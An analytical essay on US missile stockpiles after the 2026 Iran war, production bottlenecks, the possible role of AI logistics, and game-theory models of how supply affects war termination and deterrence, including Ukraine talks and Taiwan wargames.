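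On June 17 the two presidents signed a memorandum that gave negotiators 60 days to reach a final agreement. But American strikes resumed in late June, and Iran attacked bases in Jordan, Bahrain and Kuwait, according to Xinhua's *What to happen after pause of U.S.-Iran conflict in 6th month?* (2026). By July 9 American forces had completed a second round of strikes in retaliation for attacks on commercial ships, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). The bombing intensified for nearly two weeks and then paused around July 25.

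The war continued after the pause. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in early December that talks had stalled, the blockade continued and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in the spring. Counting the blockade, the war had lasted about 280 days, longer than the 261 days estimated in May from the record of past wars.

The Pentagon's inspector general reported in September that the Iran war had cost $33.4 billion by June 30, including $22.3 billion for munitions. Heavy fighting took up only 39 days of the four months covered. If U.S. forces used nearly all the munitions in those days, they used about $570 million worth a day. Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026) contrasts the inspector general's finding of "strategic inventory shortfalls" with President Trump's assurances that stocks were full.

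Numbers of individual missiles are classified. CSIS estimates them from budget documents, delivery schedules and news reports, and updated its figures in November. J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles* (2026) gives the new ones:

| Weapon | Stock before the war | Used in the first 39 days | Share used by November | Supply of new missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | About two-thirds | 600 a year, about half for allies |
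| THAAD interceptor | 360, later revised to 452 | 190–290 | About half | No deliveries since August 2023 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | 3,100 | More than 1,000 | About a third | 207 due in 2026 |

*Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the stock of Tomahawks at 3,100. The figure for expected deliveries comes from Ynet. At 207 a year, replacing 1,000 Tomahawks would take almost five years. The manufacturer plans to make more than 1,000 a year, which would cut the replacement time to one year once the new lines were running.

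The revised THAAD figure shows how uncertain these estimates are. The April estimate implied that between 70 and 170 THAAD interceptors remained. By late July, after more fighting, Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) reported CSIS's estimate that 234 to 278 remained. The figure rose because CSIS had raised its estimate of the prewar stock, which ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) gives as 452, and not because the stockpile had grown. Claims that American forces were within days of running out could be wrong by a similar amount.

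The estimated share of Patriots used barely changed between late July (65%) and November (about two-thirds). Both figures are rounded, but they suggest that by autumn American forces were firing few enough for new deliveries to replace them. At that pace, the formula gives no limit on how long the United States could continue.

CSIS has consistently concluded that the United States has enough missiles for the war with Iran. It worries about a war with China, which would use up missiles faster. CSIS judged even the prewar stockpile too small for that war.

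### Did the shortage stop the bombing?

On July 25 the New York Times reported that Trump had shelved plans for a sharp escalation after senior advisers warned him that interceptors were running low. Many accounts have since treated the shortage as the reason for the pause. *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is more cautious, saying the shortage "reportedly persuaded" him to call off a major attack.

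Two regional sources gave CBS News another explanation at the time, saying that Washington had stopped the strikes to avoid disrupting a visit to Tehran by Omani negotiators. Trump said on July 27 that mediators and states in the region had asked him to give talks another chance. A president has good reason not to tell an enemy that he is short of interceptors, so Trump's silence on the subject proves little. But the diplomatic explanation has support beyond his word, because talks did resume.

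The two accounts may describe separate decisions. The Times wrote about an escalation that never began, while CBS and Trump explained why strikes already under way had stopped. A shortage of interceptors is a much better reason for rejecting a large attack than for halting limited strikes, because a large attack would have drawn much heavier Iranian fire.

The arithmetic supports the advisers' reported warning. In late July, Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, put the remaining Patriots at under 1,000 and THAAD interceptors at about 250. At the spring's rate of use, the Patriots would have lasted about a month and the THAADs five to seven weeks. A government also stops well before the last missile if it wants some for another war, so the formula needs a reserve:

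months of endurance = (stock − reserve) / (monthly use − monthly production)

If the United States had reserved 500 Patriots for the Pacific and Europe, the rest would have lasted about 16 days. This estimate is probably low because Iran launched at a lower rate after the ceasefire than in the spring, and allies also fired interceptors.

The timing weakens the claim that the shortage alone caused the pause. CSIS's estimates suggest that the Patriot stock was already down by about half when the ceasefire began in April, yet the United States resumed bombing in late June. The stock did not fall much more in the month before the pause. Mark Cancian, the retired Marine colonel who leads CSIS's work on missile stocks, told ABC News that munitions were probably "an element of the decision" but not the only one. He also thought the United States could return to full-scale war if the president chose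 to.

The shortage probably made a large escalation less attractive, and diplomacy probably determined when the strikes stopped. The calm was short-lived. Dunlop (2026), in *Renewed Iran war raises US missile supply concerns*, reported on July 30 that American forces had just shot down several Iranian ballistic missiles in what they called an attempted surprise attack.

If a shortage of interceptors did hold the United States back, it limited how hard the country fought but did not end the war. A side that uses its scarcest weapon more slowly can keep fighting for longer, and by December both sides were fighting in a way they could sustain for years.

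### Using existing missiles better

AI logistics could help most with missiles that already exist. The United States had about 3,100 Tomahawks before the Iran war, but CSIS calculates that the thousand or so it fired may have been nearly all that its ships in the region carried. Those ships cannot reload at sea, so they have to return to port. Planning software could help planners stagger these trips and choose which missiles to move before the fighting starts. Moving more missiles to the region would help against Iran but leave fewer for the Pacific.

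Deciding when to shoot could bring larger savings. Suppose an interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile. Firing two at once stops 96% of missiles and uses two interceptors per missile. Firing a second only if the first misses also stops 96% but uses 1.2 on average, or 40% fewer. In the Patriot example, that would stretch the stock from 75 days to about 127, far more than any plausible increase in production would.

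Ballistic missiles fall so fast, and Patriot interceptors have such short range, that a battery often cannot wait to see whether its first shot worked before firing again. Firing a longer-range THAAD interceptor first leaves time to follow with a Patriot, but THAADs are even scarcer. Defenders can also save interceptors by letting some missiles land. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, has ignored those heading for open ground since 2011, and it can calculate their paths without AI. Park expects low stocks to force the United States and its partners to take more such risks. A base commander may reasonably refuse to let software choose which ones.

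The Pentagon could not easily act on better forecasts of what to order. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, released in November 2026, examined persistent munitions shortages. In *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*, Peck (2026) quotes its finding that no overarching plan links production and funding to requirements. A better estimate of how many interceptors a war would use has little value if no office is responsible for turning it into contracts.

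### Why factories are slow

CSIS estimates that a missile takes about 52 months to go from budget request to delivery. Manufacturers need 36 months or more to finish the first missile in an order, because orders exceed production capacity, and another 12 to finish the rest. The few remaining months depend on Congress and contracting officers, so software cannot shorten them much. If AI cut the 36 months by a quarter, the total would still be about 43 months.

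A shorter wait also does not mean more missiles each year, because output depends on the slowest production step. A hypothetical missile line might be able to make 650 guidance units, 900 rocket motors and 1,200 finished airframes a year. Doubling the speed of assembly would not increase its output. If fewer guidance units failed inspection and the supplier delivered 10% more, the line could make 65 more missiles a year. AI that inspects parts or predicts machine failures is therefore valuable at the slowest step but does almost nothing to raise output elsewhere.

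The bottlenecks in weapons production are mostly physical. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and will depend on imports until a new plant opens in Kentucky, which the Army expected in 2028. After decades of mergers, two companies made most of the country's large solid rocket motors, though new firms are entering the business. CSIS traces much of this to 1993, when the Pentagon told its suppliers to merge or find other work. The number of main aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to five, and the remaining companies built factories for steady peacetime orders, with almost no spare capacity. Some officers now want to make supply to units lean in much the same way.

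Missile production depends as much on orders as on factory capacity. THAAD's manufacturer can make 96 interceptors a year, but none reached American forces between August 2023 and late 2026, mainly because earlier budgets had bought so few. The services tend to cut munitions when money is tight, since missiles sit in bunkers while ships and aircraft are visible for 30 years. In 2026 the administration asked for $95 billion for munitions in the next budget and another $21 billion for the war. That is more than five times the value of the munitions the forces had used by June, and very little of it can pay for missiles delivered before 2029.

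Money does not guarantee output. In August 2026 Defense One reported that the Army had given General Dynamics $533 million for an artillery plant in Texas that had produced nothing.

The US Navy reported in December 2025 that AI software from Palantir had cut the time to plan a submarine construction schedule at one shipyard from 160 hours to under 10 minutes. As with DART in 1990, the software saved planners' time, but the Navy did not report that the submarines would be ready any sooner.

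### The case for faster production

Optimists reply that states don't need to build Patriots faster if software can help engineers design a cheaper weapon around the parts and workers that are available. In about three years, Ukraine went from making few military drones to making millions a year, in small workshops that change their designs within weeks. The American copy of the Shahed has a range of about 500 miles and costs just over 1% as much as a JASSM. Its 40-pound warhead is a serious limit, but 25 of the drones carry as much explosive weight as one JASSM for a third of the cost.

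This is a good argument for drones and for the simple interceptors that shoot them down. Cheap interceptors would leave more of the expensive ones for targets that only they can hit. The argument is much weaker for ballistic missile defense, where an interceptor has to hit an object moving at several times the speed of sound, and engineers must prove by testing that its motor and explosives are safe and reliable. Ukraine's attempt to get Patriots shows that design is not the main obstacle. In July 2026 President Zelensky met the manufacturer to discuss building them under license. The design was finished and Ukraine was eager to buy, but Defense One reported that such a deal would produce no usable missiles until 2030.

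The optimists' case is stronger for long wars, which give factories time to expand. The United States is already increasing production, with THAAD interceptor output due to rise from 96 to 400 a year, and AI could help bring the new lines into use sooner by finding suppliers, training workers and catching defects. *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams 2026) reports experts' view that neither cheap weapons nor new contracts will fix the shortage immediately. By December 2026, however, the war in Ukraine had outlasted the 52-month wait for a new missile, so one that Congress funded in the war's first weeks could have reached the front. The war with Iran had lasted nine months, too short a time for a missile ordered at its start to arrive.

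## How supply affects the decision to stop fighting

At the end of 2026, Russia and Ukraine could both continue fighting, so the war's length depended on when their governments chose to stop. Political scientists treat that choice as part of a bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and both sides would gain by agreeing on its likely result in advance.

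Suppose two states, A and B, dispute land worth 100 to each. A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and a war would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. If better logistics cut each side's costs to 9, the range would shrink to 51–69, but a deal would still be possible.

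Fearon gives two main reasons why states miss such deals. One is that each government knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and has reason to exaggerate them. The other is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Wars should therefore end when both sides expect roughly the same outcome from more fighting and can trust a settlement to hold.

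Neither condition seemed to hold when Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on November 10–11, 2026. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026) reports that Davyd Arakhamia, a Ukrainian negotiator, still thought a deal was possible by the end of the year. By December 7, when the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round in 2026, the prisoner exchange had not happened, according to Kommersant's *В Кремле не ожидают нового раунда переговоров по Украине до конца года* (2026).

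Better logistics could affect talks to end a war by making the war cheaper to continue, by changing what each government knows, or by changing what it fears from a ceasefire.

### Cheaper fighting

In game theory, a "war of attrition" is a contest in which two sides want the same prize and suffer losses every month they stay in, with each winning if the other quits first. In the lecture notes *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) calculates how fast each side gives up.

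Say that each side values the prize at V and pays c a month. A government that stays for another month pays c, and wins V if the enemy quits in that month. If the enemy's chance of quitting times V were more than c, staying would always pay. If it were less, the government would quit at once. Both sides keep fighting without being sure of the outcome only if the two are equal, so each side's monthly chance of quitting must be c/V. The war ends when either side quits, which has a chance of 2c/V a month. The expected length is one divided by that chance:

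expected length = V / (2c)

If the prize is worth $100 billion to each side and the war costs each $2 billion a month, each has a 2% chance of quitting in any month, and the war lasts 25 months on average. If better logistics cut both sides' costs by 10%, to $1.8 billion a month, the average rises 11%, to 27.8 months. The two sides' expected combined cost stays at $100 billion because the longer war uses up the monthly savings (25 months at $4 billion a month, or 27.8 months at $3.6 billion).

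The attrition equations give a different answer. In Vandenbroucke's model, equal gains for both sides in the number of weapons left the war's length unchanged, and equal gains in availability shortened it. The results differ because the game treats better logistics purely as a saving. An army that uses better logistics to send more troops into battle suffers more casualties, which raises c. Bellany's figures for the First World War implied that 20% better supply on both sides would raise yearly losses by about 7%. If c rose by 7%, the 25-month war would last about 23 months. Robots that replace soldiers on supply runs should therefore lengthen a war by lowering c, while software that gets more tanks into action could shorten it by raising c.

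The simplest version of the game gives an odd result when only one side's logistics improve. Suppose Red's costs fall to $1.8 billion and Blue's stay at $2 billion. Red is now willing to keep fighting even when Blue is less likely to quit, so Blue's monthly chance of quitting falls to 1.8%, while Red's stays at 2%. Red is therefore slightly more likely to give up first, despite its better logistics. Levin calls a similar result strange, and shows that it disappears if each side has a small chance of being the kind that never quits. If that chance is 1%, Blue gives up at the very start in 37% of wars, and the average war lasts about 17 months instead of 25, excluding the one war in 10,000 in which neither side ever quits. If Blue then cut its own costs to match Red's, the average would rise to almost 28 months. As in the attrition models, a war gets shorter when the stronger side improves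 and longer when the weaker side does.

The 11% figure indicates a direction and is not a forecast. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2022) finds that one side in the game gives up immediately if costs vary at random and the two sides would get different payoffs from quitting. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) explains that the game has infinitely many solutions if each side is unsure about the other. In that case, the game does not predict a single length for the war.

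Past pauses in fighting offer a rough test of how better supply affects the decision to stop, because they also make it easier to hold out. *Reasons for Peace*, a working paper by Ramos-Mercado, predicts that pauses make both sides slower to concede. In data on wars since the 1820s, days of negotiation that coincided with a pause in major battles were followed by more fighting. This may be because governments pause more often in the wars that are hardest to end. Ramos-Mercado tries to correct for this using changes in population and industry that the two sides could not control, but the corrected effect is orders of magnitude larger, which is a reason to distrust the correction.

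The political scientist William Zartman argues that governments negotiate seriously when they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither side can win by escalating and the deadlock is painful for both. Better logistics for both sides could preserve the stalemate while removing much of the pain. The low-level war with Iran looked like this by December 2026.

The war in Ukraine became more painful in 2026 without producing a settlement. The November talks achieved little, although they followed the month of Russia's heaviest losses. This does not refute Zartman's argument. If a war has a 4% chance of ending each month, most months will pass without peace even if both sides are suffering badly. But the argument is hard to test, because anyone can explain failed talks afterwards by saying that the stalemate did not hurt enough. PONARS Eurasia's *Part 2. Wartime Mediation* finds that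 mediators in this war worked largely outside calculations of how much the stalemate hurt. The 2022 agreement on grain exports, for example, served some of both sides' interests while the fighting continued.

The value of the prize may also matter far more than the cost. *The Obstacles to Diplomacy in Ukraine* (Slantchev and Goemans, 2024) attributes the lack of negotiations to Russia's extreme demands and Ukraine's wish to survive. V is very high for a government that believes its state will disappear if it loses, and that government will fight for a long time whether a month of war costs it 10% more or 10% less. Ukraine's allies also pay part of its costs. *Kremlin Says No New Ukraine Peace Talks Are Planned Before New Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that President Zelensky plans to press for more American military aid once the new Congress sits in January. The prospect of aid gives Ukraine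 a reason to wait, and aid would change its costs more than any improvement in its own maintenance.

### What each government knows

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) treats war as a way for governments to learn about each other, both from battles and from offers, which are easier to fake because battle results cannot be. Governments settle once they roughly agree on the odds, so a side can settle without believing that it will lose. R. Harrison Wagner, another theorist of war as bargaining, had argued that governments learn things from fighting that they cannot learn from talks. Slantchev adds that battles are hard to interpret, and that a government may learn more from its enemy's offers. In a 2006 correction, Slantchev reported a mistake in one proof, about how long it would take to reach a settlement.

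Software that forecasts breakdowns and shortages would give a government a better idea of how long it could keep fighting. Suppose the software predicts that the army will run out of vehicles in ten months and that nothing can prevent this. In Levin's version of the game, a side that must quit at a known date should quit now, since it would otherwise fight for ten more months and lose anyway. In Vandenbroucke's equations, the losing side fights on until its weapons fall to a fixed minimum or its losses reach a fixed limit, even if the result was clear months earlier. If governments had reliable forecasts and acted on them, wars would end sooner than the attrition models predict.

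A government that learns from a logistics forecast that its supplies are running out has a strong reason to hide this and demand better peace terms. If the forecast shows that the government can last for years, it would like the enemy to know, but the enemy will suspect a bluff. Publishing the data behind the forecast would show the enemy which depots and repair shops to attack.

Asako (2015), in *One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition*, shows how this can produce a long war. A strong state cannot lose militarily but does not know how close its enemy is to collapse. Suppose the strong state pays 2 a month for a prize worth 100. Fighting is worthwhile while it thinks the enemy has at least a 2% chance of collapsing each month. The state initially believes the enemy is equally likely to be fragile, with a 5% monthly chance of collapse, or durable, with a 1% chance, so its first estimate of the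 monthly chance is 3%. Every month that the enemy survives makes it look more durable. After about 27 months the estimate falls to 2%, and the strong state gives up.

The strong state could have given up at once if it had known that its enemy was durable, and the enemy would have had no reason to fight if both sides had known it was fragile. The result assumes that the losses from fighting are small enough for even a fragile enemy to take the risk. If software had secretly made a fragile army durable, the strong state would still have fought for up to 27 months, because it could see only that the enemy had not collapsed.

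*Talking to the Enemy* (Mastro and Siegel, 2023) argues that asking for talks can make a government look less able to withstand further attacks, which encourages the enemy to escalate. During the Korean War, China worried about heavier American bombing, which would have made its supply problems worse. In almost 60% of wars between states since the Second World War, there were no talks during the fighting.

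On one account, a state can risk opening talks once it has shown "resilience", the ability to keep fighting effectively despite its losses. The United States became willing to talk in Vietnam after it had sent large numbers of troops and tripled its attack flights, from 4,000 a month at the end of 1965 to 12,000 by October 1966. Better repair and supply are part of resilience, so they could make a government more willing to negotiate, provided the enemy sees the results. Seeing a brigade return to the front within a week of heavy losses might persuade the enemy, but a forecast would not.

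Long wars are difficult to explain by each side's ignorance of the other's abilities and determination. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites Fearon's later finding that both sides usually understand these well after a few years of civil war. If so, ignorance can explain the first year or two of a war but not the fifth. Briffa's results on wars between states also count against this theory, because they gave no sign that governments settle by comparing their strengths.

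The war in Ukraine supports part of each argument. Hein Goemans and Branislav Slantchev wrote in The Economist that the war could not end while the two sides' expectations were wildly different, according to the University of Rochester, where Goemans teaches. By late 2026 the two governments had watched each other fight for more than four years. But drones had closed the roads and robots had taken over many supply runs, so much of what the governments learned in 2023 was out of date and there were new things they could misjudge.

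Russia's leaders may also have had poor information about their own army. Xinhua's *Конкретных договоренностей о проведении переговоров по Украине до Нового года пока нет* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, insisted in December that President Putin hears about the front from many sources besides the General Staff, including assault troops. A spokesman would say this whether or not it was true. Better supply data would help only if officers recorded bad news and passed it upward.

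Mastro and Siegel's theory fits the war in Ukraine only partly. Ukraine began talks with Russia on February 28, 2022, four days after the invasion, when it had shown little of its resilience and Russia could easily escalate. Later that year it ruled out negotiating with Putin. The return to direct talks in 2025, after both armies had survived three years of heavy losses, fits the theory better. By then neither side lost much by talking, which may also explain why the talks achieved so little.

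### Leaders who would lose office

A government may keep fighting even when it knows it is losing. Goemans attributes this to what happens to leaders after a war. A leader who expects to lose power or go to prison whether the defeat is modest or disastrous has reason to take large risks with the country for a small chance of victory. Myerson (2021), in *Game Theory and the First World War*, similarly argues that leaders might gamble on a war when only a decisive victory would keep them in office.

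Powell describes this as a commitment problem inside a state. A settlement would leave more for everyone to share, but the leader's rivals cannot commit to giving the leader a fair part of it once they take power. Suppose a leader has a 50% chance of keeping office after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory, the country has a 50% chance of winning, and whoever holds office keeps 90% of what the country has. By Powell's formula, the leader and the enemy would both prefer some settlement to war if the war would destroy 25% of what they are fighting over. If better logistics cut the destruction by a tenth, to 22.5%, no such settlement exists.

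Vandenbroucke assumes a fixed limit on losses, but in Goemans's account, growing losses can make a leader more willing to gamble, so the limit moves as the army approaches it. Better logistics would then give a leader who is already losing more time to gamble.

In Ukraine, this explanation is plausible for both leaders but hard to test. Zelensky faces an election once martial law ends, and the constitution requires a referendum on any change of territory. Putin has no serious electoral rival, and nobody outside his circle knows how a compromise would affect his hold on power. Small Wars Journal's *Exploring War Termination in the Russo-Ukraine War* (2025) uses Goemans's theory to argue that domestic politics in both countries, along with war aims that shift with events on the battlefield, have prevented peace. But fear of losing office did not stop Zelensky from accepting an American proposal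 in March 2025 for a 30-day ceasefire that would have left Russia holding about a fifth of the country.

### Rearming during a ceasefire

A ceasefire also gives both armies time to repair equipment, train recruits and refill depots. If one of them would recover much faster, the other has reason to refuse. Powell shows that a large and rapid shift in power can make fighting rational even when both sides know everything about each other.

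Suppose Blue and Red each have a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and further fighting would destroy 20% of it. If Blue fights on, it can expect half of 80, or 40. If it accepts a ceasefire during which Red's chance of winning rises to 75%, Red can then demand 75% of 80, or 60, and leave Blue with the same 40. Blue should refuse any ceasefire that would raise Red's chance above 75%.

Better logistics would make a ceasefire harder for Blue to accept in two ways. Red could rebuild faster, so its chance of winning would rise more during a ceasefire of the same length. Fighting would also destroy less of the prize. If it destroyed only 18%, Blue could expect 41 from fighting on and 38.5 after the same ceasefire, so a truce that was just acceptable before would now be worse than fighting on.

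The attrition models leave out this effect because the sides in them don't act on expectations about the future. In Vandenbroucke's equations, more reinforcements for the winning side always shorten the war. But if the losing side expects those reinforcements to arrive during a truce, it has a reason to keep fighting now, so the same reinforcements could prolong the war.

Rearmament has been central to the Russia-Ukraine negotiations from the start. In the draft treaties of spring 2022, which the New York Times later published, Russia wanted to limit Ukraine's army to 85,000 soldiers and 342 tanks, while Ukraine proposed 250,000 soldiers and 800 tanks. When the United States proposed a 30-day ceasefire in 2025, Putin asked whether Ukraine would use the time to mobilize and receive weapons, and demanded an end to foreign military aid. Ukrainians also fear that Russia would use a ceasefire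 to rearm, as it signed ceasefires in 2014 and 2015 and invaded in 2022.

Limits on soldiers and tanks would restrict only part of a country's ability to fight. A cap on Ukraine's tanks, for example, would not have slowed the spread of its supply robots in 2026. Inspectors can count tanks in a depot, but they would struggle to check how quickly a country's workshops could repair damaged ones or how well its software could plan a new offensive.

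Russia may also be using the fear of rearmament as an excuse. A pause in late 2026 would have helped its army, which was short of recruits and whose supply routes were under attack. If Russia still refused, its leaders either expected Ukraine to gain more from a pause or believed that they could get better terms by fighting. The talks do not make clear which was the reason. The two sides would still disagree over territory even if they trusted each other.

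Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 and find that 67 of them, or 64%, ended before either side had won a total victory. This record is less bleak than the view of some analysts that talks are pointless. *Why Ukraine Shouldn't Negotiate with Putin* (2025), an article in the Journal of Democracy, uses bargaining theory to predict that negotiations will fail and the war will end on the battlefield. The record also supports Fearon's objection, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, to commitment problems as a complete explanation of war. If distrust alone kept states fighting, wars would end only when one side defeated the other or an outsider enforced the peace.

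Leventoğlu and Slantchev think fighting can solve the problem that neither side trusts the other to keep a truce. Early in a war, each side wants peace so much that it cannot convincingly threaten a long fight if the other breaks a truce, so a surprise attack looks attractive to both. As the war uses up their resources, there is less to gain from restarting it, and a truce becomes safer. Leventoğlu and Slantchev use this to explain why wars tend to end when both sides are near exhaustion. If they are right, logistics that slows exhaustion on both sides would delay the point when either side can trust a truce.

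Outside enforcement could bring that point forward. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) describes a European plan with working groups on ceasefire monitoring and security guarantees. The plan would lift sanctions step by step as Russia kept its promises, giving Russia a continuing reason to comply, and restore them if Russia broke the agreement. But Russia would have to accept a ceasefire first. When France and the three Baltic states called for an immediate one in early December, RBC's *Франция, Эстония, Латвия и Литва призвали Россию к немедленному прекращению огня* (2026) noted the Kremlin's position that the goal should be peace, not a temporary truce.

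Better logistics could also make a settlement easier to accept. Powell points out that a state may prefer to continue a war if guarding against its enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In late 2025, Ukraine and its European allies rejected an American proposal to limit Ukraine's army to 600,000 soldiers and asked for a limit of 800,000. An army of that size would be a heavy burden for a country that already relies on its allies' money. American forces report savings from predictive maintenance mostly in ordinary peacetime operations, so cheaper upkeep would probably help Ukraine more after a settlement than during the war.

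## How expected endurance affects deterrence

In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that governments are more likely to attack when they expect a quick win than when they expect a long war of attrition. He defines deterrence as persuading an enemy not to start a war because the expected costs and risks outweigh the gains. The attacker's estimate of these depends mainly on its plan. Deterrence is likely to fail if the attacker believes it can win by blitzkrieg, using fast armored forces to avoid a series of long battles. It is likely to hold if the attacker sees no way to win except by attrition. A limited attack, which seizes some territory and then defends it, falls in between.

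Germany is one of the cases in Mearsheimer's book. Hitler wanted to attack France soon after Poland fell in September 1939, but his generals resisted because they doubted they could win. Germany attacked in May 1940, once it had a plan for a rapid breakthrough.

Better logistics should help a defender deter attacks, but it should also make an attacker harder to deter. Suppose an attacker values its prize at 100, sees a 70% chance of winning, and expects each month of war to cost it 5. Its expected gain is 70, so attacking is worthwhile only if the war lasts less than 14 months. If it expects 15 months, it does not attack. If better logistics cuts its monthly cost by 10%, a 15-month war costs 67.5 and attacking becomes worthwhile. If the defender's logistics also improves, so that it can hold out 10% longer, the cost rises to about 74 and the attacker is deterred again.

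In a 2018 interview about *Conventional Deterrence*, Mearsheimer said that AI and autonomous weapons would make deterrence neither more nor less likely to work. He also named two attacks that poor military odds should have prevented, Japan's on the United States in 1941 and Egypt's on Israel in 1973. He thinks political motives outweighed the odds in both cases.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits Mearsheimer's theory, since Russian planners expected Kyiv to fall within days. Successful deterrence is much harder to identify. Military Strategy Magazine describes a dispute in the 1980s over whether NATO could deter the Soviet Union. Mearsheimer and the historian Hew Strachan thought NATO's defenses were good enough, while a RAND report warned that NATO's inability to sustain a war could tempt the Soviet Union into a quick, limited strike. The Soviet Union never attacked, but nuclear weapons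 explain that at least as well as NATO's supplies do.

A longer expected war does not always make war less likely. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) models a state that fights to keep territory for as long as the war lasts, even if it will probably lose. The Tamil Tigers, for example, ran their own state in Sri Lanka for years before the government defeated them. The model is a form of commitment problem in which states fight only if they value the future differently and expect a war of moderate length.

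Suppose the attacker has an 80% chance of winning and the defender holds all the territory until the war ends. Each year of fighting costs each side 30% of the territory's yearly value to it. The attacker discounts each future year by 5% and the defender by 20%. In the model, the two sides fight if they expect the war to last one to ten years, and settle if they expect eleven or more. The gap between their demands is widest at four years, so a defender that could last four years instead of one would make a settlement harder. This example keeps the attacker's chance of winning fixed, but a better-supplied defender would usually also be more likely to win.

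### Wargames over Taiwan

Taiwan is the most studied test of these ideas. China claims the island, and the United States might help defend it. Gerson, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, thinks a central part of deterrence is that an attacker cannot win before American forces arrive.

In *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, 2023), CSIS simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 by running a wargame 24 times. Players commanded China's forces against those of the United States, Taiwan and Japan, and each turn covered three to four days, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Dice, tables and computer programs decided combat results based on data from missile tests and past wars. China failed to conquer Taiwan in most runs. Cancian and Heginbotham report that the winning side still suffered tens of thousands of military casualties and lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens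 of ships.

Key missiles ran out early. Cancian, Cancian and colleagues, in *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*, a CSIS briefing, give these figures:

| Missile | Projected stock for the Pacific, 2028 | Result in the game |
|---|---|---|
| LRASM (air-launched, against ships) | 440 | All used in 3–7 days |
| JASSM-ER (air-launched, long range) | 500 | Gone after about 30 days |
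| Taiwan's own anti-ship missiles | 600 | All used in a week |
| Tomahawk (ship-launched) | 4,000 | Few used, because ships were mostly out of range until week four |

Defense Daily gives much higher counts. It reports that the United States typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks of the game, and puts the Air Force's JASSM stock at over 4,000. The sources agree that only a few hundred LRASMs are in stock. Planning software could not have changed that. If better targeting had saved 10% of the LRASMs, a five-day stock would have lasted about half a day longer.

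Software can help Taiwan mostly before a war, by guiding what to stock and where, because wargame players could not send troops or supplies to the island once the fighting began. A blockade would test Taiwan's stocks for longer. CSIS ran a blockade wargame 26 times, and its *Report Launch* briefing gave early findings that one ship a day could keep the population alive, but that keeping the economy running would be difficult.

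The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, later built TIDALWAVE, a simulation that focuses on supply. It covers 365 days, with major combat from day 30, and tracks each side's fuel and munitions daily. According to *Chapter 2* of the report (Creirie and Gustafson, 2026), people designed the model, and AI tools gathered and checked the data. The four scenarios combine high or low preparation and pressure on each side. For example, China starts with an oil reserve of either 600 million or 1.2 billion barrels and loses either 40% or 80% of its oil tankers to US attacks.

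In a simulation reported by Fox News, the United States became unable to continue fighting in less than half the time China did. The Heritage Foundation's *Chapter 6* estimates that initial American munitions stocks would run out in about 25 days. In one scenario, American forces needed 880 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) in five days, three to four times the estimated stock.

Greenway and Gustafson (2026) report in the *Executive Summary* that in the most intense scenarios, the United States lost ships and aircraft so quickly that some of its missiles went unused. When more ships and aircraft survived, they ran short of fuel. Logistics software would help most when fuel is short, by planning the trips of a small fleet of tankers.

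Part of China's advantage comes from the modelers' decision not to let American forces attack China's oil reserve. China imported about 11 million barrels of crude a day in 2024. If the United States cut off half of that, the smaller reserve would cover the gap for about 109 days and the larger one for about 218. The modelers also fixed the pace of operations in advance, so neither side could slow down to save fuel.

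Dispersing forces can reduce early losses. In a war game that Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick described to the House committee on China, most American forces survived the first strikes because they were dispersed and their bases were well defended. China still landed more than 30,000 troops in three days. Many small bases need many more deliveries than a few large ones, so supporting dispersed forces may be the best use of supply software in a war over Taiwan.

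None of these games can show whether endurance deters, because they all begin with China invading, regardless of each side's supplies. Greenway and Gustafson state with "high confidence" that America's weak sustainment invites aggression, but their simulation did not test this judgment about Chinese leaders.

### What Chinese writers expect

Chinese military writers prefer a short war. Dan Rice, a China specialist at Marine Corps University, traces the debate in *Protracted War against the PRC* (Arostegui, 2026), a US Army War College volume. In his 1938 lectures "On Protracted War", Mao Zedong argued that China, being weaker than Japan, should avoid a decisive battle. It should first trade territory for time, then hold a stalemate while Japan wore itself out, and finally counterattack. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, describes this as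 the normal strategy for weaker countries and says strategists usually try to decide a war quickly because modern wars cost so much.

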